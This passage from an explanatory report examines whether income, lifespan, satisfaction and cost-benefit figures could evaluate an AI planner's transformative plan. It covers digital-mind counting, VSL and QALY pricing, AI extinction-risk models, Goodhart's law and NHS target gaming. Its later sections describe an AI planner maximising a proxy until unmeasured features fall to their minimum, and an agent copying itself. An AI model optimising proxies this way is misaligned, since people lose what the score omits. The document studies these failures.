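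European statistics often count people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the national median. If the plan raised the median twentyfold, people with eleven times today's median income would count as at risk. A fixed line, by contrast, might show no poverty in a country where everyone depended on machines for food and housing and the machines' owner could cut them off at any time. Income, schooling and life expectancy are the three components of the UN's Human Development Index, so a change on this scale could make all three less meaningful at once.

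### Births and households

The usual fertility rate, like period life expectancy, applies one year's rates to a hypothetical lifetime. It is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through that year's birth rates at every age, usually from 15 to 49. It can mislead when people change the age at which they have children. The Czech rate fell to about 1.1 in 1999 as young women put off having families, but many had children later, and their generation averaged about 1.8. If people stayed fertile for centuries, most parents might be older than 49, and a rate that stops at 49 would miss their children.

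Household statistics change their meaning when customs do. In England and Wales, about 5% of babies born in 1950 had unmarried parents, and many of their mothers faced poverty or pressure to give them up for adoption. In 2021 the figure was 51%, and most of these parents lived together. A reviewer in 1950 who saw a forecast of 51% would probably have expected widespread hardship.

### Who counts as a person?

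Most indicators on the scorecard are averages, so calculating them requires deciding how many people there are. This is easy while every person has one body, but some researchers expect digital minds, meaning AI systems or computer copies of human brains that people might have moral duties towards. Such minds remain largely hypothetical, so estimates of their number are speculative. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s, though his range covers several orders of magnitude. He identifies them by outward traits such as stable goals and a consistent personality, and he doesn't claim that they would be conscious.

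Software is easy to copy, so a population of digital minds could grow very quickly. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind would be a new person or the same person running twice. They also expect that companies might keep deleting old minds and replacing them with better ones, leading to enormous numbers of very short lives.

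In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a whole society of this kind. He assumes that engineers can copy human brains into computers, and applies standard economics to the results. Most of these emulations, or "ems", are temporary copies made for a short task and then deleted. Many of the tasks take about an hour, as the copies experience it. Hanson thinks ems would regard deletion as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as death.

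Suppose the ten million humans in the commission's country live exactly as they do today and total output stays the same, but a company also keeps 90 million digital minds running. Each lasts one day before a new copy replaces it, and each rates its life 9.5 out of 10.

| Statistic | Counting humans only | Counting every mind |
|---|---|---|
| Average life satisfaction | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| GDP per person (today = 1) | 1 | 0.1 |
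| Average length of life | 80 years | Just over a day |
| Killings per 100,000 people a year | 3 | 0.3 |

The plan would deliver the promised 9.2 without making any human more satisfied. The last row holds only if deleting a copy isn't killing it. If it is, there would be nearly 33 billion killings a year. Shulman and Bostrom take this possibility seriously and suggest that dying young while others live long lives might be a great deprivation.

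Even one mind's length of life can be counted in calendar years or in experienced years. Digital minds could run much faster than human brains, and Shulman and Bostrom argue that the years they experience matter more. A mind that ran at a thousand times human speed would experience 300 years in less than four months, so a planner that counted experienced years could reach the commission's life expectancy figure in the first year.

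Statisticians would struggle to find a neutral rule for counting AIs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, gives the example of an AI agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to work on a computer network, where it is unclear whether there is now one agent or seventeen. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) considered giving the experts they surveyed a rule for telling digital minds apart, but struggled to find a suitable one. Shiller points out that a single model on one group of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and he counts a hundred because that is what the users see.

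Minds might also merge. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, imagine connecting brains until they share their memories and perhaps a single stream of attention. If ten people did this, the population might fall by nine with no deaths. The merged mind might count for less in the national average for life satisfaction than two unhappy neighbours, even if it were very satisfied.

Governments might also need a counting rule for practical purposes. Shulman and Bostrom note that an equal basic income would run out if anyone could create claimants by the million, and that elections would go to whoever could afford the most copies. They suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share one vote with their copies. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly and that weighting votes by speed might be feasible. Either rule could also be used to weight an average, but the results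 would differ, and a rule that prevents election fraud wouldn't necessarily measure welfare correctly. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, so a census that gave a hundred copies the weight of one person could ignore 99% of their suffering.

The commission could ask for separate figures for the people alive when the plan begins, so that the figures for new minds don't hide what happens to those people. This would work well until they began to copy or merge themselves. It would also leave out the new minds. Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that giving them an equal claim to everything could be disastrous for humans.

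### Statistics that would still detect harm

For most of the statistics about individuals, there is a related count that depends less on present-day customs.

| Statistic likely to lose its meaning | Count that might keep it |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy | Deaths in a year, at each age that people have reached |
| Disability rate | People whose bodies prevent them from doing what they want |
| Years of schooling | People who can't understand a contract or ballot without help |
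| Unemployment rate | People who want paid work and can't find it |
| Poverty rate | People who can't get food, housing or medical care |
| Fertility rate | People who want children and can't have them |

All the replacements count people who lack something or have died. Those that depend on what people want are less reliable, because they could fall if people stopped wanting what they lack. Violent death, hunger and untreated pain are the most likely to keep their meaning. People in the fourteenth century would have recognised all three as harms, and starving makes a person worse off whether or not they have a job, a family or a typical body. Officials would still have to choose whom to count, and they should report the number of victims as well as the rate, since adding 90 million minds to the population cut the killing rate by nine-tenths without saving anyone. They would also need independent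 access to the victims.

Health statistics can reveal trouble that official output figures hide. Soviet infant mortality rose from about 23 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 28 in 1974, and the government then stopped publishing it. In 1976, the French historian Emmanuel Todd used the rise as part of his evidence when he predicted the end of Soviet power. Later researchers found that some of the increase probably came from better recording of deaths in Central Asia. But when death rates rise or a government stops publishing them, outsiders have a good reason to investigate, even if they know little about the society.

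Evaluators learn much less from a low rate of disease, poverty or violence than from a high one. People everywhere need food and safety, so a shortage of either is bad in almost any society, but they disagree about what makes a life good once they have both. Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that whoever controlled a virtual world of digital people could probably remove disease, poverty and violence from it, but could also control its inhabitants to a frightening degree. All three rates would also be zero in a country with no conscious inhabitants.

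Hanson's ems, which are human minds emulated on computers, would score very well on health measures because they need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain. But they earn little more than the cost of running their hardware and work perhaps 12 hours a day. Hanson thinks most of them would be glad to exist, and asks readers to see that world as its residents would before rejecting it. Someone could accept every figure he gives and still find that world horrifying.

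## Can cost-benefit analysis put a price on a transformed world?

The fourth line of the commission's scorecard is a forecast that the plan's benefits will be 40 times its costs. To calculate such a ratio, analysts convert every effect they can measure, including lives saved and pain avoided, into money. Economists call this cost-benefit analysis, and it is the most developed way of approving plans by numbers. American agencies have had to do it for major regulations since a 1981 order by President Reagan, according to Great Lakes Now.

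### How analysts price health and safety

Analysts value a benefit by people's willingness to pay, the most money they would give up to have it. If 1,000 villagers would each pay up to £30 for a footbridge, it is worth £30,000 to them, even if nobody charges a toll. Cleaner air and safer roads have no market price, so analysts ask people what they would pay, or look at how much extra employers have to pay for dangerous work.

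Suppose a regulation would cut the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of a million people, so that on average ten fewer of them would die. If each person would pay $100 for the reduction, together they would pay $100 million, or $10 million for each death avoided. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million. The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small risks, not a sum anyone has agreed to accept for certain death.

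Health services more often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by health from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health). Suppose a patient would live for two years at a quality of 0.5 with the existing treatment (1 QALY) and for four years at 0.6 with a new drug (2.4 QALYs). If the drug costs £45,500 more, the health service pays £32,500 for each of the 1.4 QALYs gained. NICE, the body that decides which medicines the National Health Service in England should fund, would probably have rejected the drug under its old standard limit of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In April 2026 the limit rose to between £25,000 and £35,000, as NICE (2026) announced, so the drug would now fall within it.

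The British Treasury values a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices when it assesses public spending, as a minister confirmed in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025). The Treasury's figure is an estimate of what a QALY is worth to people. NICE's limit is lower because the health service has a fixed budget, so it takes the money for a new drug from other patients' care.

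Treasury guidance from 2021 also values a wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, at £13,000 in 2019 prices. One WELLBY is a one-point rise in life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. A youth club that raised the satisfaction of 200 teenagers by half a point for a year would be worth £1.3 million. By the same arithmetic, the commission's forecast rise from 6.8 to 9.2 for ten million people would be worth £312 billion a year, even if it came entirely from people lowering their expectations.

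### Where the practice has helped, and who objects

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, defends cost-benefit analysis in *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018). He argues that officials and the public tend to fear risks that are easy to imagine, or to follow whichever lobby is loudest, and that calculating the consequences corrects for this.

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis often cite leaded petrol. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead. Analysts at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated what lead was costing in medical treatment, special schooling for affected children and damage to engines, and found that the benefits of removing most of it would far exceed the cost to refineries. In 1985 the EPA instead cut the permitted amount by about 90%. The estimates persuaded people who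 had wanted less regulation, and an appeal to the value of children's health might not have.

The economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling attack the practice in *Priceless* (2004). In later work with Rachel Massey, they pointed out that the EPA first restricted lead in the 1970s, when scientists could not yet quantify most of the harm. The restrictions would probably have failed a cost-benefit test at that time. They also object that willingness to pay depends on how much money people have, and that someone who would pay $100 for a safer life has not agreed to let a company kill ten people for $100 million. Sunstein answers that governments can't spend unlimited sums on every risk, so they put an implicit price on lives even when they refuse to state one. This is a good reason to state the price, but it doesn't help with harms that nobody has measured yet.

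Disabled people have a more specific objection to the QALY. If a condition lowers someone's quality weight to 0.6, a drug that gives her ten more years adds 6 QALYs, while the same drug adds 10 for an otherwise healthy patient. At £30,000 per QALY, the health service would pay up to £180,000 for her and £300,000 for the other patient. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life-saving policy options* (2025) adds that the weights often come from surveys or models rather than the preferences of the people concerned. In 1992 the US government rejected Oregon's plan to ration public health care, partly because its rankings drew on a survey about life with disabilities. Since 2010, federal law has barred Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, from using a QALY threshold to decide what to cover. But if every year of life counted as 1,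 a drug that relieved severe pain without prolonging life would appear to be worth nothing.

Recent disputes in both countries have been about who controls the prices. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two air pollutants linked to heart and lung disease and early death. It said its earlier practice had given the public "false precision and confidence", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) explains that the agency will still estimate how much pollution a regulation prevents while it looks for other methods.

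According to Newsday, the EPA complained that its past estimates lacked ranges, but it could have fixed that by publishing ranges. Under President Biden, it had estimated that a proposed limit on fine particles might bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, so even a much lower figure would have justified the cost. Officials now have to compare a cost in dollars with a benefit in tons, and few people can tell whether 1,000 tons is a lot. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* concludes that the assessments will be unbalanced.

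In England, the government raised NICE's limit as part of a trade deal with the United States on medicines, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026). NICE could not make the change until ministers directed it to. NICE expects the higher limit to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. In 2015 Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that the health service was producing a QALY elsewhere for about £13,000. If that is still roughly right, £35,000 spent on one QALY from a new drug could buy two or three for other patients. The price of a year of healthy life therefore depends partly on trade policy, so the commission would need to know who set the prices behind its ratio of 40.

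### Why the prices fail for large changes

Surveys and wages show what people would pay for small changes to lives they know. If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $5 million to avoid a 50% risk of death, but most people don't have that much. The same problem arises when a plan offers people money for accepting a risk. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) estimates that a year of life is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year. It gets this by spreading a VSL of $10 million over 40 remaining years and dividing by annual consumption of about $40,000. By that figure, a person should accept a 1% risk of death in return for a permanent 6% rise in consumption.

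Scaling this up to larger risks goes wrong because extra money is worth less to people the more they have. Economists describe how fast its worth falls with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. Jones's two versions, with consumption *c* measured in multiples of today's average and death counted as 0, are:

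- γ = 1: wellbeing = 6 + log *c*
- γ = 2: wellbeing = 7 − 1/*c*

Wellbeing today is 6 in both. A person should accept a risk if the chance of surviving, multiplied by wellbeing afterwards, is at least 6. The table shows the permanent rise in consumption that this requires.

| Risk of death | Scaling up the VSL | If γ = 1 | If γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 95% | 200% |
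| 50% | 300% | About 40,000% | No rise is enough |

The value of a statistical life (VSL) works tolerably well for a 1% risk of death but is useless for a 50% risk. If the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, is 2, no amount of wealth could compensate for a risk above about 14%.

A large plan also changes how much its own benefits are worth. Analysts give less weight to later benefits, partly because they expect people to be richer by then and to need the money less. They usually take the country's growth rate as given, which is reasonable for a bridge but not for a plan that promises to raise income twentyfold. Suppose γ is 1 and incomes would stay flat without the plan. The gain in year 30 is 19 times today's income, and there are three ways to value it:

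- At the worth of an extra dollar in the country without the plan, it is 19 years of today's income.
- At the worth of an extra dollar in the country with the plan, which is a twentieth as much, it is 0.95 years.
- The actual gain in wellbeing, log 20, is equivalent to about 3 years.

If the planner used the flat-growth weights to reach its ratio of 40, the actual ratio would be about 6, and the weights for the richer country would give 2. These figures assume that the costs are small and that all the benefits are income in year 30.

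Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, tested how much such errors matter. They used a standard climate model to value a project that would hold carbon dioxide in the air at 420 parts per million until 2205. With γ at 0.5 and a 1% yearly discount for impatience, the ordinary method was wrong by $25 trillion, about 30% of the project's true value. With γ at 1, the project was slightly worthwhile, but two of the three ordinary calculations showed a loss. For a dam in Laos whose construction took about a tenth of national consumption, the ordinary method gave the right verdict for γ up to 1.5, though it got the size of the benefit wrong. It gave the wrong verdict only when γ was between 3 and 3.75. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore still be useful for a project that is very large for its country, but the commission's plan is much larger.

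Dietz and Hepburn leave out changes in prices, which cause a separate problem. A standard test of a plan is whether the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that if a plan changes prices and incomes enough, both the plan and a later proposal to reverse it may pass this test.

The British Treasury is cautious about benefit-cost ratios even for ordinary projects. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* rejects arbitrary thresholds and says a ratio below one doesn't automatically mean poor value. The review also called for better ways to assess long-term transformation, according to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, but this meant changes more like a new railway than a new kind of society.

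Willingness to pay also depends on what people want, which the plan may change. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people deciding whether to have a first child can't know what it will be like for them, and that becoming a parent may change what they care about. Similarly, people who had grown up with digital companions might refuse any sum to give them up, even if people today would pay nothing for such a life. As with satisfaction scores, the commission would have to decide whose valuations count.

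Some people whose valuations matter don't exist yet. Everyone under 30 in year 30 of a plan will have been born after it began, and a plan that changed how people meet and when they have children would change who is born. As the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out, such people can't say that a different plan would have been better for them, because they would never have existed under it.

### Disasters that dominate the sum

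To include an uncertain disaster, analysts multiply its cost by its probability. This works if probabilities fall fast enough as disasters get worse. If a disaster ten times as bad is a twentieth as likely, it adds half as much to the expected loss, and the total stays finite. If it is a fifth as likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit as analysts include worse disasters. Statisticians say probabilities that fall this slowly have a "fat tail".

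Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the probability distribution of climate damage may have a fat tail, because people know too little to put a narrow limit on the damage and further learning does not remove the problem. Under the conditions of his "Dismal Theorem", the expected loss is infinite, so a cost-benefit calculation gives no usable answer.

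William Nordhaus, whose model Dietz and Hepburn used, replied that those conditions are rare. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, simplified the theorem to a single test. Suppose the probability of consumption falling to a very low level *c* is proportional to *c* to the power *k*, so that a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. The expected loss is then finite only if

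2 + *k* − γ > 0

With *k* at 1.5 and γ at 2.5, the left side is 1 and the analysis works. With *k* at 1 and γ at 3.5, it is −0.5 and the loss is infinite. A fat tail therefore makes the loss infinite only if people also intensely dislike very low consumption.

Nordhaus thought the infinite result showed a flaw in the assumptions about people. In Weitzman's model, wellbeing falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. This implies that people would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies don't behave like this. If the worst outcome is only finitely bad, the sum can be finite. Nordhaus also estimated from the history of economic disasters that the tail of their distribution is not fat enough for the theorem to apply.

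Nordhaus's point about infinite losses applies to any plan, but the commission has no history of AI-planned countries from which to estimate how likely extreme losses are. It can still use his practical check. He suggests repeating the calculation with rarer and rarer disasters included to see whether the best decision keeps changing. If it does, the ratio of 40 means little, because it depends on which disasters the planner included.

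### Weighing AI growth against extinction

Jones applies the VSL and γ to the largest risk of all. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, he asks what chance of human extinction people should accept in return for what AI might bring. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. People should stop when:

value of a year of life, in years of consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

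With a risk of 1% a year, the right side is 10. The left side is 6 today and rises as people get richer. If γ is 1, it reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, it reaches 10 after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. With a risk of 2% a year, the right side is 5, which is already below the left side, so they should never start.

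His richer model treats extinction as a one-time risk at the moment of adopting AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

| What AI brings if everyone survives | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29% | 26.5% |
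| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| Infinite consumption, with less discounting of the future | 91% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Infinite consumption, half the death rate and less discounting | 99.2% | 91.2% | 91% |

The acceptable risk of extinction ranges from 0.9% to 99.2%. When γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing from consumption has a ceiling, so infinite consumption is hardly better than 10% growth. The model puts no such ceiling on the benefit of longer life, which Jones describes as being in the same units as extinction because both change how long people live. Discounting the future less makes people accept less risk if AI only raises consumption, but much more if it also lengthens the lives of all future generations.

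Economists disagree about γ. Dietz and Hepburn cite arguments for values from 2 to 4, evidence from research on inequality for values of 2 or less, and a study of reported happiness that puts it just above 1. Moving γ from about 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk in the first row from 35% to 4.9%. Jones finds the results for γ of 1 or less unappealing, because people would then accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption, and he uses that judgment to choose his assumption about γ.

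As in Jones and Klenow's welfare measure, the forecast life expectancy of 300 would probably count for more than the income forecast, but the value of the extra years depends heavily on discounting. Discounted from birth at 3% a year, a 300-year life counts as 33.3 years and an 80-year life as 30.2, so the 220 extra years add 10%, compared with 275% without discounting.

Jones acknowledges that he leaves things out, such as the option of waiting until AI is safer. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. Many people think extinction is much worse, because nobody would survive to rebuild or have children, so they would accept less risk than the table suggests.

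The VSL is more useful for deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a 1% risk, for which scaling up the VSL is still roughly accurate. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his main case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that portion. The best policy in that case is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, even if people care nothing for future generations.

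Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the rest, mostly where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These results depend on the ranges he chose, such as 0 to 2% for the risk. For comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a Covid-19 death risk of roughly 0.3%.

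## What happens to an indicator when a capable planner aims at it?

Income, lifespan and benefit-cost figures can mislead people about a transformed country even if nobody is trying to raise them. But the commission's planner would have compared a vast number of plans and proposed the one with the best forecasts. Optimisation pressure is how widely and hard a planner searches for ways to raise a number. It can spoil an indicator that worked well while people only watched it.

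### Four ways for an indicator to fail

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist who wrote about attempts to control the money supply. In 1975 he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it will distort whatever they want to monitor. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people often confuse.

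The regressional variant comes from random error. Suppose a government tries out 1,000 local programmes, surveys people to see how much more satisfied each one makes them, and expands the programme with the best result. That programme is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky in its survey. If the true effects and the errors both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, then:

expected true effect = measured effect × variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

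If the two variances are equal, a programme that seems to raise satisfaction by one point will really raise it by about half a point. Manheim and Garrabrant think anyone who uses an inexact measure will have this problem. But it is mild, because the programme is still the best choice and the government only has to lower the forecast. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in designing AI agents, treats it as the easiest variant to deal with.

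The effect of aiming at an indicator stops being mild if a few of the indicator's errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the goal and the measure become negatively correlated among the highest scores. For example, the planner's model of the economy might contain one bad formula that makes a handful of plans look 1,000 times better than they are. A committee comparing ten plans would probably never see one of them, but a planner searching through millions would rank them first.

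In the extremal variant, the planner pushes an indicator beyond the range in which it was a good sign. In poor countries, people with more food are generally healthier, so food per person is a reasonable indicator of health. If a planner kept increasing it, people would eventually become ill from eating too much. The relationship between food and health was always curved, but the early data covered only the rising part. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from a change of regime, in which the relationship stops holding, as it might between GDP and health if income no longer reached people as wages.

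The causal variant arises when the planner changes the indicator without changing what made it informative. Children with many books at home tend to do well at school, partly because their parents like reading. A government that delivered 100 books to every home would raise the number of books without changing how much parents like reading.

The adversarial variant requires someone with goals of their own. Suppose a government promotes regional governors who reduce the number of people below the poverty line. A governor can do this most cheaply by giving small grants to people just below the line. He can pay for the grants by cutting support for the poorest, who will be below the line either way. Manheim and Garrabrant's own example is a story, possibly a legend, in which British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

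An honest planner could run into any of the first three problems, and the fourth can arise just because the officials carrying out the plan want to keep their jobs.

### Why unmeasured features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical reason to expect damage even without errors or dishonesty. Their model has these parts:

- The state of the world is a list of features, such as health, beauty and free time. People want more of each, and each has a lowest possible value.
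- Resources are limited. Every feature uses some, so people cannot have unlimited amounts of everything.
- An AI system receives a proxy that counts some of the features and leaves out at least one. It keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out will be at its minimum. Suppose an unmeasured feature were still above its minimum in that state. The system could then reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase a measured feature, which would raise its score, so the state would not be final.

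Their example is a website that recommends videos and posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of the content and the wellbeing of the community. The true value is the sum of these four numbers, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100 because people have limited attention. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy, since wellbeing is very hard to measure. The figures below are an invented case within this model, with none of the four numbers allowed to fall below 0.

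| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Wellbeing | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers would rightly be pleased with the middle stage, but the proxy would give them no reason to stop there, because it rises by about as much in the second half of the process as in the first. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran their own version, the true value also rose and then fell, whichever pair of features they put in the proxy.

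A planner reduces an unmeasured feature because the feature uses resources that could raise the score, even if the planner has no aim of reducing it. The more thoroughly the planner searches, the less of the feature will remain by accident.

### Happiness and beauty

The theorem does not establish that people end up worse off. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), uses a smaller example to show what else is needed. People care about two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), and the value of the world is *x* + *y*. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them as follows:

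2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each extra unit of happiness therefore takes twice as much to produce as the one before. The best world has about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total value of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the planner maximises *x* alone.

Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6. The planner first uses the spare resources, then has to trade beauty for happiness.

| Beauty | Most happiness possible | Value of the world |
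|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Using the spare resources makes the world better. Giving up the first unit of beauty adds 0.42 units of happiness and giving up the last adds 0.08, but the planner makes both trades because each raises its score. The world's value ends at 4.25, well below where it began.

If the world had started at (2, 2), which is worth 4, the planner would have taken it to the same final state and left people slightly better off. So optimizing the same proxy harms people who start in a good position and helps those who start in a poor one.

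### What has to be true for the proxy to do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a general condition under which maximising a proxy does harm, and settled on a requirement called compactness. Roughly, if someone keeps changing the world in any one direction, the changes must eventually exceed the available resources or make the world worse than any given level. If this holds and some unmeasured feature can fall low enough, maximising the proxy will eventually make the world worse than any given level.

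Neth thinks this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in the happiness and beauty example, yet the planner still improved the world that started at (2, 2). The floor of 0 on beauty protected people. The theorem covers what would happen if the floors were lower, but in reality they may not be.

The condition is too strong because it excludes any account of value that limits how bad things can get. If the worst possible world has a value of 0, then every state that resources permit has a value of at least 0. If we ignore the floors, as the condition does, a feature could then fall forever without the value dropping below 0. As an example, Neth replaces *x* + *y* with a formula that ranks every world in the same order but stays between 0 and 1. Compactness fails, yet the planner still sacrifices all the beauty and people are still worse off. Nordhaus made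 a related complaint about Weitzman's theorem, which also depended on unlimited losses.

Neth proposes two other conditions.

- Minimal Balance: in the best possible world, at least one unmeasured feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today, and every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's.

Minimal Balance guarantees that maximising the proxy will not lead to the best world. It holds in the example because the best world contains 3.32 units of beauty. Actual Balance guarantees that the planner will eventually leave people worse off than when they started. It holds for the world at (3, 3), since no world without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but not for the world at (2, 2).

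These conditions require less than compactness, so they are easier to accept. Someone who doubts that value comes in exact amounts can accept Actual Balance as long as they can rank possible worlds, and can accept Minimal Balance if they can identify the best one. In some cases, neither condition holds. For example, if beauty is worth twice as much as happiness and takes the same resources to produce, a planner that maximises beauty is right to ignore happiness.

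The commission has to ask whether Actual Balance would hold for its own country, and an AI planner complicates this question by increasing the available resources. If the limit in the example rose from 20 to more than 65, a planner starting from (3, 3) could push happiness above 6, and a world with no beauty would then be better than today's. It would still be much worse than the best world, which would be worth just over 10. So someone who thinks gains in one feature can always make up for losses in another should expect a twentyfold rise in income to outweigh a great deal of neglect.

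But if value is *x* multiplied by *y*, a world without beauty is worth nothing however happy it is, and no increase in resources helps. Many people think of political freedom, or of having other people who love them, in roughly this way. Much of the disagreement over the commission's plan would be about which kind of features the scorecard leaves out.

Neth points out that these results concern where a search ends, not how soon the harm begins. A plan might do good for decades before then. Changing the proxy or stopping early would help, but only if people noticed things getting worse.

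Besides leaving features out, a proxy can make the dangerous mistake of rewarding a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) deals with proxies that give a little credit for something useful only as a step towards the goal. Suppose a planner earns 100 points for spending a national fund on new hospitals, after which the country needs 49 years to refill the fund, and 5 points for each year that the fund is full. Building hospitals earns an average of 2 points a year, and never building them earns 5. The planner will therefore never spend the fund, although holding it for a year earns only a twentieth of the credit for spending it.

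### English hospitals

Real institutions rarely push an indicator as far as these models assume, but targets in the English health service produced both large gains and several of the predicted failures. From 2001 the government gave each health service organisation a yearly star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets, including a few key ones such as how quickly ambulances reached emergencies. Managers with poor ratings faced public shaming and might lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called the system "targets and terror".

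The reported results were impressive. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Some ambulance services reached only 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes before this became a key target, and afterwards even the worst reached nearly 70%. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. All three had the same kind of health service as England but no star ratings.

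Bevan and Hood then looked at how organisations had achieved these figures.

- A third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In some records there was a spike in arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over.
- Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours, because the clock started at the door.
- Patients were supposed to move from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, so some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.
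- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

The eye clinic is a nearly pure case of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Doctors' time was fixed and the target covered only new appointments, so the clinic improved its figures by taking time from the unmeasured appointments, without falsifying anything. The ambulance spike, by contrast, is a recording problem, which auditors can at least look for.

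Patients' accounts help show how much of the improvement was real. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in an independent survey said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. The official figures were far too high, but patients also reported an improvement of eight percentage points. The health writer Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE quotes in an account of Bevan's research, had no doubt that the system cut waiting times.

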